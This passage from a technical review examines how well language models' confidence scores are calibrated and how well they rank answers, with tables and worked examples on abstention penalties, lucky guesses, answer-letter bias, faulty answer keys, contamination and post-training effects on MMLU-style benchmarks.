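| Phi-2 | 80% | 44.7% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Phi-2 | 50% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80% | 48.5% | 37.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% | 46.2% | 29.9% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 36.9% | 23.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 36.2% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

For Phi-2, self-verification has a higher AUROC than the summed score (0.759 against 0.693) but a higher risk at both levels of coverage, because it ranks a less accurate set of answers. Self-verification ranks the answers selected by averaging, which can differ from those selected by summing. Even if the least confident 20% of the summed answers were all wrong, their overall error rate for Phi-2 would be 46.2%, compared with 46.6% for the averaged answers. The same calculation shows that summing is also more accurate for both Qwen models.

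For Qwen2.5 7B, the choice of confidence score also depends on the planned coverage. The summed score has lower risk at 80% coverage, but self-verification has lower risk at 50%. With risk limited to 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions using self-verification and only 33% using the summed score. The thresholds were chosen on the test data, so these results are not guaranteed to hold on new questions.

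Self-verification also requires a second pass through the model, and it is not always better. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, the summed score beat self-verification for Qwen2.5 7B at both levels of coverage. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification with the default prompt had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than random, for a distilled DeepSeek model of similar size. But that model answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so this result is weak evidence about stronger models.

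### Should tests penalise wrong answers?

Most benchmarks score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so on a four-option question a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring rewards guessing and helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They propose that mainstream tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. For example, the instructions might be to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points. This is the threshold rule from above, with c = 9.

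The proposal makes abstaining the best choice for an unsure model and penalises overconfidence, which AUROC ignores. Stating the penalty in advance is also fairer than applying it afterwards, because the best confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalty.

The main difficulty is that which model scores higher can depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that any single score has to assign a value to abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions) counts it the same as a right one. They compare a model that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer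 loses c, the first model scores 4.95 − 0.05c per 100 questions and the second scores 72 − 8c. The second model scores higher if c is below about 8.4, and the first does if c is above that.

Neither result shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain. The second model might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Kalai and colleagues' explicit penalties make the choice of c visible, but different users still need different values. If a benchmark published a confidence score and a correctness label for every answer, each user could calculate the result for any penalty without rerunning the model. However, this would not test whether the model itself declines to answer, which matters to people who use it without a separate threshold.

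It is also uncertain how much changing incentives would accomplish. TruthRL applies such penalties directly in training, rewarding a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Zhang and colleagues report that retraining a model with a different reward for abstaining barely changed how often it answered. This result covers only one training method, and developers might respond to new benchmarks in other ways, but it suggests that a model trained under one penalty may not adjust when a test's instructions specify another.

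### Comparison with models trained to abstain

A model trained to abstain usually has no adjustable threshold, so it occupies a single point on the risk-coverage plot. Zhang and colleagues compare such a model with selective classification at matched coverage. If the trained model answers 70% of the questions, they set the selective classifier's threshold so that it also answers 70%, then compare the risks.

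Even then, the trained model may have a lower risk because it is better at withholding wrong answers or because training made it better at answering. To separate these two causes, suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each system answers 700.

| | Threshold on the original model | Model trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the start | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 240 | 240 |
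| Net errors removed by better answering | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong answers given | 160 | 110 |
| Selective risk | 22.9% | 15.7% |

Each system withholds 300 answers, 80% of which were wrong, so they are equally good at choosing when to abstain. The trained model has a lower risk only because it answers more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of open-ended factual questions. With plain token probabilities as the confidence score, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, 84.6% were wrong, about the same as the 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which removed errors equal to about 5% of the questions answered.

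This led them to train a model only for accuracy and then apply a threshold to a separate confidence score from a small classifier run on the model's internal activations. At matched coverage, this method's average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than that of TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods of training models to abstain. The advantage over TruthRL is somewhat uncertain, since the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But its users can still change the coverage by moving the threshold.

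Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, and the classifier worked well only after the researchers refitted it to the trained model. A threshold or confidence score fitted to one version of a model therefore needs checking after every update. The tests used open-ended questions, so the differences may be larger or smaller on multiple choice, but the comparison at matched coverage works the same way.

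## What the multiple-choice format does to both metrics

### Lucky guesses

On a four-option test, random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. These lucky guesses lower AUROC even if the model's confidence scores show exactly which answers are guesses. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among the m options on the rest. It reports a confidence of 1 when it doesn't guess and 1/m when it does. All the answers with confidence 1 are right, and so is a share 1/m of the answers with confidence 1/m, so ECE is zero apart from sampling noise.

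Every wrong answer is a guess. A known answer always scores higher than a wrong one, while a lucky guess ties with it and earns half credit, so

AUROC = [k + (1 − k)/(2m)] ÷ [k + (1 − k)/m]

| Share known (k) | Options (m) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.86 |

In every row, the model's confidence perfectly separates the questions it can answer from those it guesses on, so AUROC varies only with accuracy and the number of options. For a weak model on MMLU, 0.75 could be the highest AUROC that any confidence score can achieve. For the same model, the maximum would be 0.86 if the questions had ten options, as most in MMLU-Pro do, and 1 if they had no options and blind guesses never succeeded.

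Partial knowledge can lower AUROC further. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the other half. It guesses between the remaining two and reports a confidence of 0.5. Compared with guessing blindly on that half, accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.75 and ECE stays at zero, but AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.83 because more of the uncertain answers are right by luck.

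Real models do seem to eliminate options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled the options from several questions about the same text and had models match each question to an option. On QuALITY, a reading test, each group had five questions and twenty options. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell from 71% to 47%. A model that either knew the answer or guessed blindly would have fallen only to about 64%, so gpt-oss-20b had probably been ruling out weak options in the original format. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model in the test, lost only three points. The longer prompt does not explain the drop, because every text model did at least as well as on the original questions when the wrong options in the pool were correct answers from other groups instead of plausible distractors.

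*SinhalaMMLU* (2025) tested the effect of the number of options by removing one wrong option from five-option exam questions. Accuracy rose for every model, and confidence tended to rise too, but for Qwen2.5 72B the correlation between the two fell from 0.76 to 0.68. That fall is consistent with the guessing calculation, but the relation between confidence and accuracy was inconsistent across models.

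### Preferred letters and positions

Many models favour certain options regardless of their content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) distinguishes a preference for a letter, such as A, from a preference for a position in the list. Either preference raises the favoured letter's logit and therefore its answer-letter probability.

Suppose the right option has a logit of 1 and the three wrong options have logits of 0, but the model adds 1.5 to the logit of whichever option is labeled A. The table shows the model's answer to the same question as the right option moves down the list.

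| Letter of the right option | Letter chosen | Confidence | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | A | 0.49 | 0 |
| C | A | 0.49 | 0 |
| D | A | 0.49 | 0 |

Without the position preference, the model would choose the right option in all four orders, with a confidence of 0.48. With it, the model's confidence and whether its answer is correct both depend on where the right option appears. Over the four orders, mean confidence is 0.57 and accuracy is 0.25.

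The usual remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average the probability given to each option's text. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the four rotations of the list are enough to put every option at every letter once. In the example, the right option averages 0.42 and each wrong one 0.19, so the averaged prediction is now correct.

Khan, L and Misri (2026) measured what this does to ECE and AUROC in *Bits or permutations?*. They gave two small open-weight models 1,200 questions, 300 each from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and two other benchmarks. The smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose the letter D 40% of the time. On 77% of the questions, its answer changed in at least one of eight orders of the options. The last two rows show a version of this model compressed to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

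| Model | Orders | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | One | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Four, averaged | 0.579 | 0.547 | 0.032 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | One | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Four, averaged | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.084 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | One | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | Four, averaged | 0.391 | 0.477 | 0.087 | 0.658 |

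Averaging over option orders improved ECE much more than AUROC. When the model's choice changes with the order, no option keeps a high average probability, so confidence falls on the questions where the model was choosing by letter. For Qwen3-1.7B, lower confidence accounts for 0.117 of the 0.156 drop in ECE, and higher accuracy for the rest. The 0.032 for Qwen3-0.6B is close to the noise floor for this many questions.

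The compressed model chose A in 78% of cases. When asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, it chose A in all four orders, but averaging its probabilities over those orders still favoured the right option, flashlights and extra batteries, by 0.38 to 0.24. Averaging can also overcorrect, because a strong letter preference pulls every option's average towards 0.25. It turned the model from overconfident to underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.39 and an accuracy of 0.48.

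Letter preferences matter less for stronger models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks and found that more accurate models changed their answers much less often when the options were reordered (a rank correlation of −0.95). Still, on questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the right answer.

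One remedy estimates a model's letter preference from 5% of the questions and divides it out of the probabilities on the rest. This narrowed the range from 16.7 to 9.6 points but hardly affected how often answers changed. A second remedy combines each order of the options with its reverse, which narrowed the range to 8.2 points and made answers change less often. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. A confidence score based on agreement between orders would be at its maximum for these errors.

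### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. This includes unclear questions and questions with several correct options or none, so the share with a wrong key is smaller. The error rate is much higher in some subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the sampled questions had an error and about a third had the wrong key.

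A few errors in the answer key can noticeably change both metrics. Model B from the first section assigns a confidence of 0.98 to 900 answers, of which 882 are right, and 0.18 to 100 answers, of which 18 are right. If the key wrongly marks 30 of those 882 right answers as incorrect, which is 3% of the test, ECE rises from 0 to 0.03 and AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.81.

| | Correct key | 30 wrong keys |
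|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Answers scored 0.98 and marked wrong | 18 | 48 |

The model now appears overconfident, and someone who studied its 48 confident errors would find that 30 of them were correct answers.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives a formula for the effect of random label errors:

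measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.03, the formula predicts that an AUROC of 0.90 would fall only to 0.88. This drop is smaller than the one in the example because the formula applies the same error rate to answers marked right and answers marked wrong. In the example, every answer marked right is right, but 30 of the 130 marked wrong (23%) are also right. This percentage grows as a model makes fewer real errors, so wrong keys distort AUROC most for the most accurate models.

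Errors in the questions can greatly distort ECE within a subject. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B got 57% of the sampled virology questions right, but 93% of those without errors. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.93, it would have been calibrated on the error-free questions but had an ECE of 0.36 on the full sample.

### Questions seen in training

Benchmark questions and their answers are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of this in professional law and formal logic, where models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model that had memorised the published answers would show this pattern. The evidence is weak because some questions were counted as faulty for being unclear, and their published answers are still usable.

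Memorised answers make confidence scores look better than they will be on new questions. Suppose a model has seen half of the questions on a test and gets all of them right with a confidence of 0.99. On the other half, it gives every answer a confidence of 0.85 and gets 70% right.

| | Whole test | New questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.50 |

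The AUROC of 0.79 comes entirely from distinguishing seen questions from unseen ones, which is no use to someone who asks only new questions. Memorised errors in the answer key are even more misleading, because the model gives a false answer with high confidence, the test marks it correct, and both metrics improve.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Overconfidence then can't raise ECE much, because it can't exceed the error rate. A model that reports a confidence of 1 for every answer and gets 98% right has an ECE of 0.02. AUROC becomes imprecise because few errors are left to rank. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of questions, up to half of the 98%-accurate model's apparent errors are correct answers.

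Pooling options across questions makes an existing test harder, whereas the standard remedy is to write a harder test. In the tests by Eltahir and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 96% on both QuALITY and RACE, another reading test. Pooling lowered these scores to 92% and 93% respectively, nearly doubling the number of errors without any new questions. It also lowers the chance of a lucky guess on QuALITY from one in four to one in twenty. However, an option written for one question may also correctly answer another, so the researchers had to screen for these cases to avoid marking correct answers as wrong.

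### The same questions with and without options

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) measured the effect of the format directly by asking nine models the same short factual questions with and without answer options. The questions came from three datasets, of which SimpleQA was the hardest and TriviaQA the easiest. GPT-4o-mini wrote three plausible wrong options for each question and graded the answers. The models stated their confidence in both conditions. The table shows some of the results.

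| Questions | Model | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| FaVIQ | GPT-4o | 56.2% | 81.4% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5% | 81.4% | 0.153 | 0.101 |
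| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |

Accuracy rose in every case. ECE fell for all nine models on SimpleQA and FaVIQ, and for seven of the nine on TriviaQA. Lucky guesses explain only part of the higher accuracy. If GPT-4o-mini had guessed on every SimpleQA question it could not answer without the options, its overall accuracy would have been about 31%, well below its actual 47%. It must also have recognised some correct answers it could not produce, or ruled out some wrong options.

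Answer options seem to have lowered GPT-4o-mini's ECE on SimpleQA mainly by making the questions easier. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, mean confidence is about equal to accuracy plus ECE, which gives 0.83 without options and 0.79 with them. The model's confidence barely changed, while its accuracy rose by 39 points. This is a simpler explanation than Chhikara's, which compares the drop in ECE to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

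The increase in GPT-4o's ECE on TriviaQA also has a different explanation from Chhikara's, which is that the options inflated the model's confidence. With options, GPT-4o got only 4.5% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of its ECE of 0.083. At least 0.038 must therefore come from underconfidence, on answers that were right more often than their scores implied. This probably happened because GPT-4o kept giving scores of around 0.9 to answers that were nearly always right.

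Chhikara did not measure AUROC. The guessing calculation suggests that providing answer options could lower AUROC even as it improves ECE, because lucky guesses add correct answers that no confidence score can predict.

### From multiple choice to free-form answers

The SimpleQA results show that ECE measured with answer options can't substitute for ECE measured without them. On the same questions, with the same way of asking for confidence, GPT-4o would seem well calibrated with options and badly calibrated without them. A threshold fitted to multiple-choice answers doesn't carry over to open-ended ones either. At a stated confidence of about 0.8, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 47% with options and 8% without.

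In a multiple-choice question, the correct answer is normally on the list. The renormalised answer-letter probabilities build this in, because they must add up to 1 even if every option is wrong. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to two of every five QuALITY questions and allowed the models to reply "none", seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an option for 87% to 100% of the unanswerable questions. Adding "none of these" as a printed option in the ordinary format lowered this rate for every model. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), making "none of the above" the correct option lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence in most MMLU subjects. Confidence in a listed option is therefore partly confidence that the list contains the answer, and free-form questions have no such list.

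Free text also lacks a single token that stands for the answer. A model might give "Einstein" a probability of 0.5 and "Albert Einstein" 0.4, so neither number reflects its 0.9 confidence in the person. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and using the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence score. Choosing the largest group and measuring it on the same samples makes the score too high on average. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one makes up about 62% of ten samples on average. The paper therefore also tests a version that chooses the answer from one set of samples and measures its frequency in another.

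The best way to ask for confidence may depend on the format. *CritiCal* (2025) compared asking models how confident they were in their answer with asking how uncertain they were about the question. Asking about the answer gave better ECE and AUROC on multiple-choice benchmarks, while asking about the question gave better ECE on open-ended ones. But the two groups of benchmarks contained different questions, so the format may not explain the different results.

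*Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested two datasets as both open and multiple-choice questions. For open questions, changing the prompt used to read token probabilities changed whether those probabilities or the model's stated confidence had the higher AUROC in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For multiple-choice questions, this happened in none of 10. The multiple-choice format may make confidence look less sensitive to the prompt than it is in ordinary use. But part of the difference comes from the prompts' wording. Both multiple-choice prompts told the model to answer with an option letter, while the simplest open-question prompt gave no instructions. When that prompt was replaced with one that asked for just a short answer, the clear reversals in ranking disappeared for open questions too.

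Multiple choice remains useful for comparing confidence scores because its labels don't depend on a grader. Grader errors can change which score ranks best, as *MCQA-Eval* (2025) confirmed by simulating them. A score that separates correct from incorrect answer letters well, within subjects and on unseen questions, is a good candidate for free-form use. Before relying on it there, a developer still needs a sample of free-form answers with carefully checked labels to confirm the ranking and fit a new threshold.

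## What has been measured on language models

### Pretrained models and GPT-4 (2022 and 2023)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues mainly tested pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text, and found that their answer probabilities were well calibrated. Plaut and colleagues point out that this result comes from a single series of models, and that the one fine-tuned model in the study was quite miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues did not test how well the same probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones.

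In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain why pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log P(next token) over the training text. This average is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token follows, so a token given a probability of 0.7 should come next in about 70% of similar cases. Because the argument is about which text comes next, it applies to whether exam answers are true only if the training text usually follows such questions with the right answer.

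Good calibration also seems to extend beyond multiple choice. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base (pretrained) models are well calibrated on open-ended questions when the confidence score comes from sampling answers and comparing their meanings.

In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model's ECE on a subset of MMLU rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options instead of only the chosen one, which makes the error look smaller. For example, a model that always gives its chosen option a probability of 1 and is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.15 on its chosen answers. Its ECE over all the options is only 0.075, because the three rejected options have a probability of 0 and are right 5% of the time. GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 could therefore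 describe a model that is almost always certain of its answer.

### Fifteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues then tested 15 chat models on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and three other multiple-choice benchmarks, with two wordings of the prompt. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter over the whole vocabulary, and grouped the answers into ten equal-mass bins. Most models were clearly overconfident, and typically gave probabilities above 0.95 even to groups of answers that were right only 60% of the time. This table shows the accuracy and AUROC of ten of the models, averaged over the benchmarks and prompts.

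| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.569 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.727 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.597 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 |

Plaut and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with AUROC but only −0.07 with calibration error. In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, the correlations were 0.83 and −0.21. They conclude that as chat models become more capable, the models' probabilities will get better at ranking answers but not better calibrated.

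The second half of that conclusion rests on only 15 models. With so few, a measured correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.46, so a moderate improvement in calibration with accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Calibration can also change without a change in accuracy. The Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration error than the Llama 3.0 models but about the same accuracy.

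The probabilities helped predict correctness in nearly every model. Plaut and colleagues tested 280 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and score (the probability or the highest logit), and AUROC was significantly above 0.5 in 233 of them. Without the Falcon and Llama 2 models, it was significantly above 0.5 in 197 out of 200.

AUROC was unusually low on WinoGrande, which asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. In the 14-model version, the average AUROC was 0.58 on WinoGrande and 0.72 on ARC-Challenge, though GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.78 on WinoGrande. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the average was low because WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick models. The number of options probably matters too, because lucky guesses are more common on a two-option test.

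### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

Tao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, testing 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. They compared three signals: the length-normalised probability of the response, the model's stated confidence, and a hedging score that a second model assigns to the wording. They used the same prompt template for every model and computed ECE with ten bins.

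Averaged over all the models, the hedging score was about 10% better than the next-best signal on both ECE and AUROC, which is useful for anyone who sees only a model's text. But Tao and colleagues checked the second model's ratings only in a small experiment, so the advantage might not hold if a different model did the rating.

Most of their evidence on what affects confidence comes from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba released in many sizes and variants.

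| Factor | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | Larger models had lower ECE and higher AUROC, except for AUROC with the hedging score |
| Reasoning | The same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off | Reasoning improved both measures |
| Quantisation | Qwen3 at full precision and in two compressed formats | Compression usually made both measures slightly worse, typically by less than 5% |
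| Architecture | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B | The first model had better hedging scores on both measures |
| Subject | Mathematics, biology, health and physics against law, philosophy, history and psychology | AUROC was over 10% higher in the first group |

The benefit of size levelled off, and the 8-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as much larger ones. The smallest models were often close to random, and their high AUROC with the hedging score came from badly formed replies, as explained earlier. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, had the most noticeable effects on small models. With stated confidence, however, it slightly improved them.

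Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters. Tao and colleagues rightly treat this result as tentative, since it rests on one pair of models.

In the reliability diagrams of Tao and colleagues, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%, but Fu, Ozaki and their colleagues found that it makes the answer-letter probability more overconfident. Much of the difference comes from measuring different confidence signals, because a model whose letter probability is close to 1 after reasoning can still write "probably" or report a confidence of 70. A developer who turns reasoning on should therefore avoid relying on the letter's probability alone.

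The difference between subjects is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues suggest that the structure of reasoning problems helps models form more informative confidence. But AUROC also tends to rise as models get better at a task, and the comparison does not correct for accuracy in each subject. Biology and health also involve much factual knowledge, so the subjects do not divide cleanly into reasoning and knowledge.

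Tao and colleagues also ranked the 80 models by both ECE and AUROC. With the hedging score, the two rankings had a correlation close to zero, so a model's calibration gave almost no indication of how well its hedging separated right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence and hedging gave similar rankings by ECE but much less similar rankings by AUROC. One likely reason is that most models are overconfident on both signals, which makes ECE depend heavily on accuracy, and accuracy is the same for both. AUROC has no such shared component.

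### Does post-training harm calibration?

OpenAI found that post-training made GPT-4 much less well calibrated, but Tao and colleagues found that it improved both ECE and AUROC for all three confidence signals in Qwen3 models of every size they compared. The two studies also differ in ways other than the models they tested.

| | GPT-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Probabilities of the option letters | Length-normalised probability, stated confidence and hedging score |
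| Required reply | An option letter | A short explanation, an answer and an expression of confidence |
| Benchmark | Subset of MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
| ECE after post-training | Higher | Lower |
| AUROC after post-training | Not reported | Higher |

Results for stated confidence and hedging may differ from results for answer-letter probabilities because they measure different signals. A pretrained model has had little or no training in following instructions such as "report your confidence from 0 to 100", so the number it writes may have little to do with its answer. Post-training teaches the model to follow such instructions, so its written confidence can improve even while the probabilities of its answer letters become less calibrated.

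This explanation is less complete for the length-normalised probability. That score also comes from token probabilities, but it mostly measures how predictable the wording is, so it can hide a change in the letter's probability. Its ECE can also fall just because accuracy rises. As an invented example, suppose post-training raises the average score from 0.90 to 0.95 and accuracy from 45% to 65%. The gap between them shrinks from 0.45 to 0.30, even though the model has become more confident.

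A uniform shift in confidence cannot explain the higher AUROC, but a difference in skill might, because a more skilled model tends to have a higher AUROC. The two versions of a model also may not have been scored on the same questions, because Tao and colleagues exclude replies that break the required format, and pretrained models probably produced more of them.

The models may also respond differently because their developers use different post-training methods. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. The GPT-4 result is evidence about letter probabilities, and the Qwen3 result is mostly evidence about confidence in written replies. To settle the question for letter probabilities, researchers would need to compare pretrained and post-trained versions of many open-weight models on the same questions, with a prompt that asks only for a letter. Plaut and colleagues could not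 do this because they couldn't get many of the pretrained models to answer in a consistent format.

Xie and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the training method. They trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same data:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers, with the same objective as pretraining.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.
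- DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

One argument is that only supervised fine-tuning should produce calibrated probabilities. Reinforcement learning keeps increasing the probability of whichever response earns more reward, even if the advantage is slight, so probabilities drift towards 1. DPO rewards a larger gap between the probabilities of two responses, regardless of their actual frequencies. The table shows the results on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, with letter probabilities renormalised over the options.

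| Benchmark | Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Original | 78.2% | 0.196 | 0.803 |
| CommonsenseQA | Supervised fine-tuning | 83.5% | 0.014 | 0.847 |
| CommonsenseQA | GRPO | 80.2% | 0.189 | 0.786 |
| CommonsenseQA | DPO | 81.8% | 0.172 | 0.803 |
| HellaSwag | Original | 79.6% | 0.182 | 0.809 |
| HellaSwag | Supervised fine-tuning | 91.3% | 0.040 | 0.898 |
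| HellaSwag | GRPO | 85.4% | 0.137 | 0.807 |
| HellaSwag | DPO | 89.4% | 0.100 | 0.850 |

Over all seven tasks, average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and to 0.117 with DPO. Average AUROC barely changed with GRPO (0.806 to 0.809) and fell to 0.785 with DPO. The abstract's statement that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence is stronger than these averages support.

Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, and the CommonsenseQA results support this explanation. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimated mean confidence of 0.98 for the original model and 0.99 after either GRPO or DPO. Accuracy rose by more than this slight increase in confidence.

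The original Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show how much reinforcement learning harms a well-calibrated model. A better test would apply GRPO to the supervised fine-tuned model and check whether its ECE rises from 0.014. The fine-tuning data covered all seven tasks, so that model's calibration may be worse on a task it was not trained for.

Letter probabilities aren't always overconfident, either. Xie and colleagues tested four other models without extra training. GLM-4 9B had an ECE of 0.025 on CommonsenseQA and 0.016 on HellaSwag, while Gemma 3 4B had 0.295 and 0.357. A developer therefore can't infer how well calibrated a model is just from knowing that it is a chat model.

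### Does a more accurate model rank its answers better?

Plaut and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and AUROC, whereas Tao and colleagues stress that accurate models can have unreliable confidence. Their main example, Qwen3-235B-A22B in reasoning mode, answered 67% of MMLU-Pro correctly, about 15 percentage points less than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1, but had some of the best results on all three signals.

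These findings are compatible, because a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy and AUROC leaves about a third of the variation in AUROC unexplained. For example, four chat models had accuracies between 67% and 70%, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. In the study by Tao and colleagues, the larger Qwen3 models generally had higher AUROCs with token probabilities and stated confidence, which fits the correlation if those models were also more accurate.

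The 15 chat models are not independent examples either, since most belong to a few families. If the Llama 3 and GPT models rank their answers well because of how their developers trained them, the correlation would overstate the effect of accuracy. Comparing a smaller and a larger model from the same developer partly avoids this problem. Among the 15, the more accurate model had the higher AUROC in five such pairs and the lower AUROC in two others. Accuracy rose from 53% for Yi 6B to 70% for Yi 34B, while AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Accuracy also rose and AUROC fell between Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

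Some of the correlation also comes from the multiple-choice format, because lucky guesses limit AUROC more when accuracy is low. With four options, the formula from the previous section gives a maximum AUROC of 0.60 at an accuracy of 29%, like Falcon 7B's, and 0.97 at 87%, like GPT-4o's. AUROC can therefore rise without a model getting better at recognising its own uncertainty.

The choice of confidence signal can also create exceptions. Xie and colleagues computed AUROC twice, first from the option letters' probabilities over the whole vocabulary and then from those probabilities renormalised over the options. These are their results for CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question.

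| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, whole vocabulary | AUROC, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7% | 0.610 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.761 | 0.803 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.7% | 0.552 | 0.820 |
| GLM-4 9B | 81.8% | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.1% | 0.797 | 0.847 |

With renormalised probabilities, AUROC rises with accuracy across all five models. With probabilities taken over the whole vocabulary, Gemma 3 12B's confidence scores appear to barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones, although its letter probabilities contain as much information as those of the other models. Xie and colleagues found nearly the same ordering on HellaSwag.

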